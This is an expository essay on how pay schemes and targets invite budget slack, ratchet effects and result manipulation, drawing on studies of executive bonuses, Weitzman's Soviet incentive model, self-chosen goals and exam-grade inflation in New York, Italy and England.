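A firm can use past results to limit slack. Chow and colleagues found in 1991 that people built in less slack when they couldn't propose a budget below a minimum set from their earlier results. This worked as well as a pay scheme designed to make people tell the truth. But once people know that today's result will become tomorrow's minimum, they have a reason to produce less today. This ratchet effect takes more than one or two periods to appear fully.

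Suppose the sales manager now earns 5,000 for reaching her target and another 100 for each machine above it. Her target this year is 100 machines, and next year's target will equal this year's sales. She has had a lucky spring and could sell 120 this year, but she expects to sell only 110 next year.

| Sales this year | Bonus this year | Target next year | Bonus next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
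| 120 | 7,000 | 120 | 0 | 7,000 |
| 110 | 6,000 | 110 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

Doing her best costs her 4,000, so she will stop at 110 sales at most, and nearer 100 if she isn't sure about next year. The firm loses at least ten sales and pays her more than if she had done her best.

The damage depends on how much the firm raises the target after she beats it. If the firm raised it by only half of the excess, selling 120 would give her a target of 110 and a total of 12,000. Selling only 100 would still give her 11,000, so she would sell all she could.

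Firms do seem to revise targets in this way. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices*, studied the practice and its effect on accruals, the accounting entries that let a firm record income or costs in a different period from the cash. A manager who has already sold 120 machines can use accruals to try to report fewer. Later researchers cite the paper, along with work by the economist Kevin Murphy, as evidence that ratcheting is common in executives' annual bonus plans. Ettredge and colleagues (2008) found ratcheting in the hours auditors budget for their clients, though they said larger studies or experiments might give more powerful tests.

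A target that rises after a good year doesn't prove that anyone has a reason to hold back. Suppose the manager sold 120 machines because she won a customer who will order 20 every year. She loses by having done well only if her new target is harder to reach, and 120 is now no harder for her than 100 was before. *The Ratchet Effect*, a 2022 article in Management Science, uses a model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes checking whether good performance makes managers think their next target is more difficult, which seems a much better test.

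### Executives who influence their own standards

Chief executives have more say over their targets than sales managers do, and fewer people above them to object. Murphy (2000), in *Performance standards in incentive contracts*, separates internal standards, which management can directly affect by what it does this year or last, from external standards, which it can't easily affect. A target of 5% more profit than last year is internal, because a chief executive can make next year's target easier by reporting a little less profit this year. A target of growing faster than a group of competitors is external. Murphy found that companies choose external standards when past performance is a noisy guide. This is a sensible reason, but it means that firms with external standards differ from the others, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the standard itself.

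Executives can also gain from the choice of what to measure. Suppose a board pays its chief executive in proportion to a score that gives equal weight to share returns and earnings. This year she scores 12 on returns and 4 on earnings, for an overall score of 8. If the board decides at the end of the year that returns deserve three-quarters of the weight, her score rises to 10. Next year the two results are reversed, the board gives earnings three-quarters of the weight, and she scores 10 again. Although the results are reported accurately, her pay is 25% higher in both years than it would be under fixed, equal weights.

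Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011), in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, argue that some powerful chief executives get boards to change their pay contracts in their favour after the contracts are set. In American data, they attribute at least 10% of the link between chief executives' pay and performance to these changes. Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, replied that almost all firms change contracts after setting them, whether or not the chief executive is powerful, and that the original analysis attributed the whole pattern to the powerful ones. He also thinks a board acting in the shareholders' interest might make such changes, for example if it learned during the year that a currency swing had made earnings meaningless.

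In *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* (2014), Morse and colleagues answered that good contracting can't explain why firms lost value after switching measures. That is a fair point, although firms may also switch when they are already heading for trouble. On whether standards drift in the executive's favour, Wan's criticism is less reassuring than its title suggests. If nearly every firm changes its contract after seeing the results, the problem may be wider than Morse and colleagues thought. That depends on whether boards also shift the weights when doing so would cut the executive's pay.

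### Results that land just above the target

The other way to make a target easier to hit is to adjust the result. If executives didn't do this, about as many firms should just miss a target as just beat it. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017) found in *Compensation goals and firm performance* that many more just beat it. According to Washington University, where two of them worked, many firms hit their profit target exactly or beat it by a penny a share, and very few missed by a penny.

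The main sample in the 2016 version of *Compensation goals and firm performance* has 5,810 awards to chief executives at 974 large American firms, all tied to figures such as earnings per share, sales or profit. One test found a clear jump at the target for earnings per share (p = 0.01), but no significant jump for sales (p = 0.41) or profit (p = 0.46). A second method found jumps for all three, with very high t-values, but it drew 1,000 random samples from the same data and compared the averages. Drawing more samples would raise those t-values without adding information, so the first test deserves more trust.

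The researchers also looked at relative goals, such as finishing in the top half of a group of competitors. Results did not bunch above these goals, and slightly more firms just missed than just met them. Competitors publish their figures only after the year ends, so a firm can't adjust its result to land just above the goal. This fits manipulation, but it also fits honest effort, since a manager who works harder in December to reach a target also needs to know how far away it is.

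The accounts help to tell these apart. Firms that just beat their earnings-per-share goal had higher abnormal accruals (accruals beyond what their business would predict) and smaller increases in research spending than firms that just missed. Firms that just beat a profit goal had held down selling and administrative costs. Bennett and colleagues don't claim that the goals caused any of this, because firms choose their goals and the two groups may differ in other ways. Unexpectedly, the firms that just beat their goals had bought back fewer shares, even though buybacks raise earnings per share.

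Most of these plans don't pay a lump sum at the target, so something else must explain the bunching there. One possibility is the ratchet, since an executive who expects a good result to raise next year's target has little reason to go far beyond this year's. Targets did follow past performance, and firms that narrowly beat a target were 8.8% more likely to meet the next one. But the comparison group included firms that had missed their targets, and firms in trouble often miss again. Another possibility is fear of dismissal. Missing a target added 1.5 percentage points to a chief executive's yearly chance of being forced out, more than doubling it. The sample included only 31 forced departures, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

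These data are better evidence that executives manage results than that they get easy targets. The median firm's earnings per share came out almost exactly at the target, and the average firm fell slightly short. If boards had accepted the sort of slack the sales manager wanted, nearly all firms would have beaten their targets comfortably. Average sales and profits were above target, so those targets may have had some slack.

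### Should bonuses ignore the budget?

In a typical bonus plan, the bonus starts when a manager reaches 80% of the target and stops growing at 120%. Each of these points gives the manager a different reason to do something foolish. Jensen would therefore stop using budgets and targets to decide pay, but keep budgets for planning.

Managers who are just below 80% of target gain by pulling sales forward. At one heavy-equipment manufacturer, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished them at great expense in a warehouse near the customer. Managers far below 80% gain by making a bad year worse, because they have already lost the bonus and every cost they move into this year makes next year's target easier. Managers above 120% gain by saving sales for later.

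A bonus scheme with no floor or cap can still reward managers for making results swing from year to year if pay doesn't rise in a straight line with performance. Jensen gives an example in which a manager earns 10,000 for reaching 80% of budget, 12,000 for 100% and 20,000 for 120%. Meeting 100% every year earns the manager 12,000 a year. Alternating between 80% and 120% earns an average of 15,000 a year, even if the business gains nothing from the swings.

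He therefore wants pay to rise in a straight line with output, and the line to stay the same when the target changes. If the sales manager earns 100 for each machine, then selling 100 machines earns her 10,000 whether her budget was 80 or 120, and she gains nothing by misstating what she expects. A constant rate isn't enough if it applies only above the target. Stevens's students earned a constant five cents a unit, but only for units above their own budget, so every unit they took off the budget raised their pay.

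A firm that adopts straight-line pay still has to choose the rate per machine, and if it cuts the rate after a good year, the ratchet returns. Jensen accepts that straight-line pay won't stop dishonest managers from overstating their results, and he recommends good controls and heavy penalties. He also cites experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people gamed goals that carried no money, so removing the bonus would not remove every motive for gaming.

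Jensen's estimate of the gains is the weakest part of his case. He thinks productivity could rise by 50% to 100% where such systems exist, but he relies on the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how the lathe operators limited their output. Roy estimated that his shop could gain between 33% and 150%. We can't infer much about a modern sales department from one shop in the middle of the last century, and Jensen says he knows of no good overall estimate.

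The usual argument for negotiating targets is that superiors learn things they didn't know. *The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (2007) reports that letting managers take part in setting budgets gives them a chance to build in slack, but also leads them to reveal what they know, so the better-informed superior leaves less room for it. These opposite effects could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether participation increases slack. But the evidence is correlational, and superiors who already know a lot about a department may be more willing to let its manager take part.

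Managers do reveal information while they bargain over targets, but the director hears most of the bad news and little of the good. A sales manager whose biggest customer is about to close a factory will mention it at once. If she has just found a new customer, she has good reason to wait until the target is settled. In the company that Jensen describes, units presented their plans by concentrating on why they might not meet them, and the more convincing they were, the lower their plans went.

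Separating pay from the budget would remove her reason to hide the new customer. It would also remove much of her reason to think hard about the forecast, since a careless guess would not lower her pay. Jensen expects unbiased forecasts once managers trust the new system, and he may well be right. But an unbiased forecast can still be wrong by 30 machines in either direction, which matters because the factory has to decide how many to build.

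## Can a pay scheme lead people to choose demanding targets?

In theory, a pay scheme can make an honest target the most profitable one. Getting people to choose a demanding target is harder, because an employee who expects a poor year earns most under such a scheme by setting a low target. When employers and researchers have tied money to self-chosen goals, people have often chosen cautiously, and in one university course the money seems to have lowered students' marks.

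### Paying for the forecast

Straight-line pay rewards output but not careful forecasting. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a scheme that pays for the forecast as well as the output. Soviet planners had introduced it in 1971. They needed reliable forecasts because their factories supplied one another. If a steelworks delivers less than it promised, the tractor plant it supplies stops, and unexpected extra steel is of little use.

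Under the scheme, a manager announces a target and earns *b* for each unit in it. If she produces more, she earns *a* for each extra unit. If she produces less, she loses *c* for each missing unit. The rates must satisfy *a* < *b* < *c*. For a target *t* and an output *y*, her pay is:

- *bt* + *a*(*y* − *t*) if she reaches the target, which equals *ay* + (*b* − *a*)*t*;
- *bt* − *c*(*t* − *y*) if she misses it, which equals *cy* − (*c* − *b*)*t*.

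The first expression rises with the target, because *b* is greater than *a*. The second falls as the target rises, because *c* is greater than *b*. So if she knows what her output will be, she earns most by announcing that amount as her target. With rates of 1, 2 and 3 and an output of 100, announcing 100 pays 200. Announcing 80 pays 160 + 20 = 180, and announcing 120 pays 240 − 60 = 180. By contrast, Stevens's students were paid extra only for units above their own budget, which gave them an incentive to set it low.

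Managers rarely know their output in advance. Suppose the manager considers raising her target by one machine. If she turns out to sell more than the target, the change earns her *b* − *a*, because she is paid the full rate for a machine that would otherwise have earned the lower one. If she falls short, the change costs her *c* − *b*. Let *q* be the probability that she misses. She should keep raising the target until the two balance:

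(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*) = *q*(*c* − *b*), which gives *q* = (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, *q* is one half, so she should announce a target that she is as likely to miss as to reach. The next table again assumes that her sales follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Target she announces | Pay if sales are certain to be 100 | Average pay if sales vary |
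|---|---|---|
| 80 | 180 | 179.8 |
| 90 | 190 | 188.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 192.0 |
| 110 | 190 | 188.3 |
| 120 | 180 | 179.8 |

She earns the most by setting an honest target, but setting it ten machines too low costs her only 3.7, or about 2% of her pay. The firm could double that cost by setting the rates at 0, 2 and 4, but her average pay for an honest target would then fall from 192 to 184, because she would lose more from bad luck.

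The firm can also decide how cautious it wants her to be. If it raises *c* from 3 to 5, *q* falls to a quarter and her best target falls to about 93. Weitzman recommended setting *b* in proportion to the value of a promised unit, *a* to the value of an unexpected one, and *c* to the cost of falling one unit short. Raw materials would need a high *c* because a shortage spreads through every later stage of production. The official Soviet standards were cruder, requiring *a* to be at least 30% below *b* and *c* at least 30% above it. When both gaps are exactly 30%, the best target is again one that the factory misses half the time.

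A manager who dislikes risk will announce a lower target than the formula gives, and the firm can't use Weitzman's model to work out how much lower unless it knows how strongly she dislikes risk.

### Honest targets and demanding targets

An honest forecast can be easy to meet. A manager who plans to work little and sell 80 machines earns most by announcing 80. Her only incentive to sell more is the *b* she earns for each machine she both announces and sells, and a piece rate of *b* would give her the same incentive.

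The scheme can lead her to set a more ambitious target if she can make up for a bad year by working harder. Suppose she counts the effort of making each extra machine as 2.5. That is less than the 3 she would lose for each machine she fell short, so she will always make up a shortfall. Replacing the 3 with 2.5 raises *q* to (2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1), or two thirds. She will announce about 104, expect to need extra effort two years out of three, and reach the target every time. If she counted the effort as more than 3 per machine, she would accept the penalty and go back to announcing 100.

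Weitzman thought the scheme could also be useful outside planned economies. A contractor building an experimental reactor for the American government knows more about the likely cost than the government does. A contract that shares overruns and savings gives the firm a reason to misstate its initial estimate. Under the three rates, the firm would earn the most by making that estimate as accurate as it could.

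### What happens if the base moves

In the Soviet version, planners gave each factory a tentative target and a bonus for reaching it. The factory could then choose a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus changed by *b* for every unit it moved the target. The ratchet effect returns through this starting point, or base.

Suppose *b* is 2 and the sales manager has a base of 100 machines, with a bonus of 200 for announcing and reaching it. She could sell 120 machines this year and 110 next year. Next year's base will equal this year's sales, and the bonus for reaching it will still be 200.

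| Sales this year | Pay this year | Base next year | Pay next year for selling 110 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 240 | 120 | 180 | 420 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 220 | 420 |

Each extra machine she sells raises her pay by 2 this year and lowers it by 2 next year. If the base follows sales for five years, her total pay is 5 × 200 + 2 × (sales in the fifth year − 100), so her sales in the first four years don't affect it. Since selling takes effort, she will sell as little as she can get away with until the last year. She still benefits from announcing her sales accurately, so the firm will receive a good forecast of sales that she has deliberately kept low.

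Soviet planners tried to solve this by fixing the bases and rates at the start of each five-year plan. Extra output in the first year would then not raise the base until the next plan, and Weitzman thought this made the problem considerably less acute. But the instructions vaguely allowed targets to be reassigned in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories. A manager who expects such changes will hold back output regardless of what the plan promises. Weitzman's analysis leaves the problem out. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to address it with a two-period version in which planners adjust targets to past performance. Later accounts blame the ratchet for the scheme's failure in practice.

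Laboratory experiments have mostly tested whether such schemes reduce slack over a few rounds. In Waller's 1988 experiment, a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack among risk-neutral people but not among risk-averse people, roughly as Weitzman's model predicts. A minimum budget did just as well in Chow and colleagues' 1991 study and is simpler than a scheme with three rates, but it is prone to the ratchet effect. Simplicity matters because Weitzman had seen sporadic reports of Soviet enterprises struggling to understand the three-rate scheme.

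### Choosing from a menu

A simpler scheme is a menu of targets, in which the employer sets a few goals, attaches larger rewards to the harder ones and lets employees choose. This rules out trivial goals and pays people for committing to more.

A large American financial company tried such a scheme in call centres whose staff collected overdue credit card balances. In *The Effects of Reward Type on Employee Goal Setting*, Presslee, Vance and Webb report that employees chose one of three goals for a month of persuading customers to pay electronically. The easy goal, 105% of the centre's baseline, paid $100; the moderate goal, 110%, paid $350; and the hard goal, 125%, paid $1,000, about 30% of an average monthly salary. Employees who missed their chosen goal got nothing, and those who exceeded it got nothing extra.

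These rewards favour ambitious goals so strongly that an employee's best choice can be a goal they will probably miss. Suppose someone expects to reach 105%, with a standard deviation of ten points.

| Goal | Chance of reaching it | Reward she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 105% | 50% | $50 |
| 110% | 31% | $108 |
| 125% | 2% | $23 |

The worker should choose the moderate goal, even though she is more than twice as likely to miss it as to reach it. An employer who treats the goals workers choose as forecasts will expect too much.

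Employees' choices from the menu did reveal something about their ability, since those who had done better the month before chose harder goals. Jeffrey, Schulz and Webb (2010), in *Factors Affecting Goal Difficulty and Performance*, found the same among 476 call-centre employees choosing from a similar menu. They also found that employees who were more concerned with managing the impression they made chose easier goals. The Istanbul experiment suggested the opposite, as workers who cared about their image aimed slightly higher. One possible reason is that missing a goal is more embarrassing in front of a manager than in front of a stranger who sends an emoji.

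The form of the reward also mattered. Employees at two centres received cash, and those at three others received points of the same retail value, which they could spend on goods such as barbecues and video cameras.

| | Cash | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the easy goal | 17% | 42% |
| Chose the hard goal | 36% | 20% |
| Performance, as a share of the base | 119% | 114% |
| Reached the moderate goal, if chosen | 44% | 60% |

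Presslee and colleagues explain the difference by mental accounting, people's habit of treating money from different sources as if it were in separate accounts. People count a cash bonus as part of their salary, so missing it feels like a small loss, but they count a television on its own, so missing it feels like a larger one. People who stand to win goods therefore choose an easier goal to improve their chance of getting them. Another explanation is that most people value $1,000 of catalogue goods at less than $1,000, so they are less willing to work hard for them.

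The evidence that cash improved performance is weak. The company chose which centres got which reward, so the study effectively compares two centres with three, even though it covers 570 people. Once the researchers adjusted for the previous month's performance, the overall difference between cash and goods was no longer significant (p = 0.21). Every centre used the menu, so the study can't show whether offering it raised performance.

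The menu still had a ratchet effect, because managers set the June base from May's results, and the base rose at every centre. Employees who understood this would have had good reason to hold back in June. Jeffrey and colleagues examined how much such concerns affected employees who had reached their goals.

### Letting workers choose the goal and the bonus

Employers can also let workers name any goal instead of choosing from a menu, with a bonus that grows with the goal. Goerg and Kube (2013) tested this in *Goals (th)at Work?*, the library experiment in which self-chosen goals raised output. They hired 105 people for half a day each and randomly assigned them to five pay schemes. Everyone received a fixed €22. One group also earned ten cents for each book they found. A second group named a goal and earned ten cents for each book in the goal, but only if they reached it. A third group named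 a goal and earned ten cents for each book they found, whether or not they reached it. The last two groups worked under a goal set by the employer, with a bonus for reaching it.

| Pay for books | Average goal | Average books found | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cents a book, no goal | | 102 | |
| Ten cents for each book in own goal, if reached | 102 | 116 | 64% |
| Ten cents a book, with an unpaid goal | 144 | 117 | 32% |
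| Bonus for reaching the employer's goal of 100 | 100 | 112 | 80% |
| Bonus for reaching the employer's goal of 50 | 50 | 92 | 100% |

Workers whose bonus depended on their goal chose much lower goals than workers whose pay did not (102 books against 144), but found just as many books. Neither group's goals were a good forecast. Goals tied to a bonus were on average 14 books below what workers achieved, and the other goals were 27 books above.

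An all-or-nothing bonus encourages this caution. If the sales manager earned 100 for each machine in her target, but only if she reached it, her best target would be about 84. She would reach it 95% of the time and expect to earn about 7,900, compared with 5,000 if she announced a target of 100. Linking the bonus to the size of the target stops her from proposing zero, but she still leaves 16 machines of slack because a miss would lose her the whole bonus. Under Weitzman's scheme, a small miss would lose her only a little, so she would announce 100.

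The other weakness is that workers have no reason to continue once they reach the goal. In the library, those with a paid goal slowed down after reaching it, while those who earned ten cents a book throughout did not. Weitzman's scheme deals with this problem by paying a rate *a* for each unit above the target.

The self-chosen bonus cost the employer the least, at 25 cents a book including the fixed €22, compared with 30 cents with an unpaid goal and 33 cents with no goal. But part of the saving came from paying no bonus to the third of workers who missed their goals. Those workers were less happy at the end of the day, and the saving might be smaller for an employer who needed them back the next morning. The experiment could not test this, because it had 25 workers in each of the main groups and they never came back.

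*Self-Chosen Goals* reports a laboratory test of a similar contract. Dalton, Gonzalez Jimenez and Noussair (2016) expected workers who chose their own goal and bonus to do better than workers on a piece rate. Only the men did. Women set lower goals than men and exceeded their goals by more, so they missed part of the bonus they could have earned. An earlier draft had reported that women did worse than on a piece rate, apparently because they were slower to raise their goals as they got better at the task. Because the result changed between drafts, it is weak evidence about women in general, but it shows how the contract can fail. The contract rewards people for knowing what they can do, so someone whose goal doesn't keep up with their skill earns less than they could.

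A later paper by the same researchers, *The Dark Side of Monetary Bonuses* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Dalton and Noussair, 2019), suggests that a bonus can itself lead workers to set lower goals. Its model predicts this for workers who are loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. The library workers did set lower goals, but the experiment did not show that loss aversion was the reason.

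### When paid goals made students do worse

The most discouraging result comes from a seven-week economics course at Lund University in Sweden. Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025), in *Performance Incentives in Education*, offered students money for reaching a grade. The C goal paid 2,000 kronor (about $220) for a C or better, and the A goal paid 4,000 for an A. All 425 students first said which goal they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the A goal, the C goal, the goal they had chosen, or no goal. Students had reason to answer truthfully because they had a 30% chance of getting the goal they chose.

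Most students (86%) preferred the C goal, the more cautious choice. By their own estimates, this was a slight mistake. On average, they thought they would have a 45% chance of an A with the A goal and an 80% chance of a C with the C goal, which made the A goal worth 1,784 kronor and the C goal 1,593. But only 5% of the students who sat the exam got an A, and 44% got at least a C. At those rates, the A goal would have paid about 200 kronor on average and the C goal about 880. The students were far too optimistic about their grades, but their cautious choice protected them from most of the consequences.

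| Goal | Students | Effect on course marks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, assigned | 62 | −0.30 |
| C goal, assigned | 60 | −0.17 |
| Student's own choice | 130 | −0.17 |

Together, the three groups did 0.20 standard deviations worse than students without a paid goal (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the money to help, and almost no students expected it to do harm. Taken separately, only the A goal had a clearly significant effect. The estimates rely on a long list of controls that the researchers chose in advance, and with fewer controls the effect is smaller and less certain.

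Letting students choose a goal did not remove the harm. Students who got the goal they chose did better than those assigned the A goal, but the difference of 0.13 is about the size of either estimate's standard error (0.10 and 0.14). They did no better than students assigned the C goal, but most of them had chosen the C goal, so the two groups had much the same goal. The harm was clearest among students who got a goal they hadn't wanted. They did 0.36 worse than students without a goal, and most of that came from students who wanted the C goal and got the A goal. So choice seems to have helped mainly by sparing weaker students an unrealistic goal, which the university could also have done by offering everyone the C goal.

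Students with a paid goal studied more at first, reported no loss of motivation and did as well as the others on homework. They did worse only in the exam. Students assigned the A goal had raised the grade they were aiming for, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that some of them realised during the exam or shortly before it that they would miss it, and lost heart. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure what students thought in the exam room. The explanation also fits the finding by Clark and colleagues that students gain more from goals for tasks, such as practice exams, than from goals for grades.

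In Lund, men lost 0.28 standard deviations and women almost nothing, whereas men in the laboratory had gained from choosing their own paid goals. Because these results conflict, it is risky to base a scheme on how men or women are expected to respond.

### Keeping ambitious objectives out of pay

Instead of designing a better bonus, a firm can let people set ambitious objectives without tying their pay to the results. Google's OKRs, with expected grades of 0.6 to 0.7, depend on this separation. Suppose a team thinks it can ship three features this quarter, and five if everything goes well. If it gets a bonus for reaching its objective, it will set a target of three. If the grade has no effect on pay, it can set a target of five, ship three and report a grade of 0.6.

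It is hard to separate OKR grades completely from decisions about pay and promotion. Google's guidance says that OKRs are not a full evaluation of a person but can summarise what that person has worked on. A manager deciding on a promotion has also seen the grades. If staff suspect that a grade of 0.6 counts against them, they will promise three features again, even though the written policy hasn't changed.

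There is very little controlled evidence on whether the approach works. The unpaid goals in the library come closest, since those workers earned the same for each book whatever goal they named. Taking the goal out of the bonus raised the average goal by 41%, but the workers found only one more book. This supports the claim that people aim higher when their goal doesn't affect their pay, but there is no sign that they achieve more. The workers also fetched books alone for half a day, so the result may not apply to a team developing software over a quarter.

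Corgnet, Gómez-Miñambres and Hernán-González (2016), in *Goal Setting in the Principal-Agent Model*, give a little more support. In their experiment, average performance was higher with goals than without them, even though the pay incentives were weaker. But the employer set the goals, so the result is not evidence of whether people set demanding goals for themselves.

A direct test would randomly assign teams in the same firm to have their grades count towards pay or not, then measure the teams' output rather than their grades. No published trial of OKRs seems to have done this. Google's success doesn't settle the question either, because Google differs from its competitors in many other ways.

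Even if a pay scheme leads people to choose demanding targets, the firm will still need a separate forecast. The library workers with unpaid goals aimed for 144 books and found 117. If a factory built machines to match goals that were missed by the same proportion, about a fifth of the machines would be left over.

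## Do outside marking and common standards stop inflation?

Outside marking can stop schools from inflating their pupils' results. A common standard does less, because it reveals low pass levels without obliging anyone to raise them. Unlike students who grade themselves, a teacher who adds two points to a pupil's essay gains no marks of her own, but she can still be tempted because she knows the pupil and officials may judge her school by how many pass.

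Several kinds of check can limit this, and they work in different ways.

| Check | How it works | Where it was tried |
|---|---|---|
| Another marker | Someone with no stake in the result marks every paper | New York, fully from 2013 |
| Random checking | An outsider watches the test, or re-marks the work, in a sample of classes | Italy, 2010 |
| Common yardstick | Pupils from every school or state also sit the same test, and officials compare the results | American states |
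| Publication | Outsiders see the figures and look for odd patterns | New York, 2011 |

### Exams marked by the pupils' own schools

Pupils in New York State have to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school. For most of the 2000s, teachers at each pupil's own school marked the exams. Scores ran from 0 to 100. The main pass mark was 65, but 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. Too few pupils scored just below the pass marks, and too many scored on or just above them.

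To measure the inflation, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out the scores near the pass marks, and used it to estimate how many pupils should have had the omitted scores. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 100 pupils at every score from 60 to 65, but the records show 56 at each score from 60 to 64 and 320 at 65. Then 220 pupils (5 × 44) are missing below the pass mark, and there are 220 too many at it.

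By this method, teachers lifted about 6% of all core exams over a pass mark, or some 93,000 papers. They lifted 43.9% of the papers within reach of one. The second figure probably understates the share of near-failures that got through, because the papers counted as within reach include some that would have scored the pass mark anyway. In the example, this measure gives 220 out of 600, or 37%, although teachers raised 220 of the 500 pupils who should have failed, or 44%.

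Some of this might have been honest correction. State rules required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. But even honest re-marking inflates results if only failing papers are re-marked. Suppose a pupil deserves 63, and any marker is equally likely to give her 61, 63 or 65. One marking passes her a third of the time. If the school re-marks her paper when she fails and uses the new score, she passes five times in nine. A classmate who also deserves 63 but gets 65 the first time keeps that score, because passing papers aren't re-marked.

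Dee and colleagues don't think honest re-marking explains the pattern. In maths and science, almost all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65, whereas honest second marks would have fallen both above and below the cutoffs. English and history papers showed at least as much inflation, although the re-marking rule didn't cover them.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers in New York probably raised marks to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Their teachers raised 41.3% of the papers within reach of a pass, compared with 44.2% in the comparison schools. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated marks no more than schools that had met them, and the practice was already common in 2001 and 2002, before those targets existed. If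 the conclusion is right, separating pay from targets, as Jensen proposes for firms, would have done little to stop inflation in New York.

The inflation ended in two steps. The table gives the share of papers within reach of 65 that teachers raised in each June's exams.

| June | What changed | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Nothing yet | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | State bans re-marking of near-misses | 17.2% | 13.0% |
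| 2012 | Teachers from other schools mark the pilot schools' papers | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Teachers from other schools mark everyone's papers | None detectable | None detectable |

The 2012 comparison is the best evidence for outside marking. Between 2011 and 2012, inflation fell by 16.8 percentage points in the pilot schools, leaving almost none, and by 0.7 points in the others. The city didn't choose the 164 pilot schools at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between them and the rest. The comparison can't show whether outside marking would have been enough without the ban, because the ban already applied to every school with outside marking.

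The larger fall, in 2011, is harder to explain. The Wall Street Journal reported the suspicious scores in February, the New York Times followed two weeks later, and the state banned re-marking in May. Teachers who marked papers that June knew about the new rule and knew that reporters could see the pattern, and either could have changed their behaviour. An education official told the Times that the anomalies had been known for some time, so the department's knowledge of them had not been enough to stop them.

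### Monitors in randomly chosen classes

In 2010 all second and fifth graders in Italian primary schools sat tests in Italian and maths run by the testing institute INVALSI. It sent external examiners to a random sample of 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 classes, which makes their effect easier to isolate. The examiner stayed in the room during the test and then copied the pupils' answers onto the official answer sheets. In the other classes, teachers from the same school did both jobs.

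Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, found that pupils with an examiner in the room gave 5.5% to 8.5% fewer correct answers than pupils in schools without one, depending on grade and subject. In fifth-grade maths, the gap was 3.6 percentage points, compared with an average of about 65% correct in schools without an examiner. The gap was larger in the south (8.9%) than in the north (2.6%).

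Nerves about having a stranger in the room don't seem to explain the lower scores, because fifth graders with an examiner reported feeling, if anything, calmer than the others. Test answers also varied more within their classes, as one would expect if fewer children were copying or getting answers from a teacher, and pupils' rankings on the test matched their earlier school grades more closely. Bertoni and colleagues can't tell whether the teachers or the pupils had been cheating in the other classes.

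Teachers' pay and pupils' progress didn't depend on these tests, and INVALSI didn't publish schools' results, though many people expected the government to use them to judge schools one day. The distortion still matters for comparisons between regions. Suppose pupils in a southern region would get 58% of answers right with an examiner watching, and pupils in a northern one 60%. With inflation of the sizes above, unwatched classes would report about 64% in the south and 62% in the north. *Counting rotten apples* (2014) reports this kind of reversal in the actual regional rankings after correcting them for manipulation.

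Other classes in a school with an examiner also scored lower than classes in schools without one, by 0.8 of a percentage point in fifth-grade maths. Their teachers may have feared that the examiner would look in on them, or may not have wanted to outshine a colleague whose class was being observed. Random checks therefore reduce inflation beyond the classes that examiners visit. In a school with five classes, one examiner would remove 3.6 points of inflation from the observed class and 0.8 from each of the other four, or 6.8 in total. That is about 38% of the 18 points that five examiners would remove.

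The Italian scheme was badly designed as a deterrent, however, because schools learned about a week beforehand whether an examiner was coming, so teachers in the other 82% of schools knew they were safe. Expecting to be checked seems to make employees' self-ratings less lenient, but checking only a few people deters the rest only if they don't know who will be checked. Suppose a teacher values a better class result at 1 and not getting caught at 20. If there is a 7% chance that someone will re-mark the papers, her expected loss from cheating is 1.4, which is more than she would gain, so she stays honest. If she knows that nobody will re-mark them, she has nothing to lose by cheating. INVALSI could have deterred more teachers by choosing the classes after the schools had sent in their answers, though an examiner arriving then couldn't have seen anyone whispering answers during the test.

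The effect didn't last either. In *External Monitors and Score Manipulation in Italian Schools*, Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues tracked it using the new random samples that INVALSI drew in later years. Schools that had had an examiner still showed less manipulation one year later, but not two years later. Schools visited every five years would therefore be unaffected for most of that time.

### When England cancelled its exams

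England stopped using outside markers for two years from 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Exam boards normally mark A-levels, the exams that most university applicants sit at 18. In 2020, teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to bring each school's grades into line with its past results. The model lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades. Pupils protested, and within days the government let them keep their teachers' grades.

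In 2021 teachers used coursework, mock exams and other evidence to decide grades, with no statistical adjustment. Ofqual's figures for England show how the share of top grades changed.

| Year | Who decided the grade | A-level grades at A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exam boards | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teachers, after the government dropped the model | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exam boards, with lenient grade boundaries | 35.9% |
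| 2023 | Exam boards, with boundaries close to those of 2019 | 26.5% |

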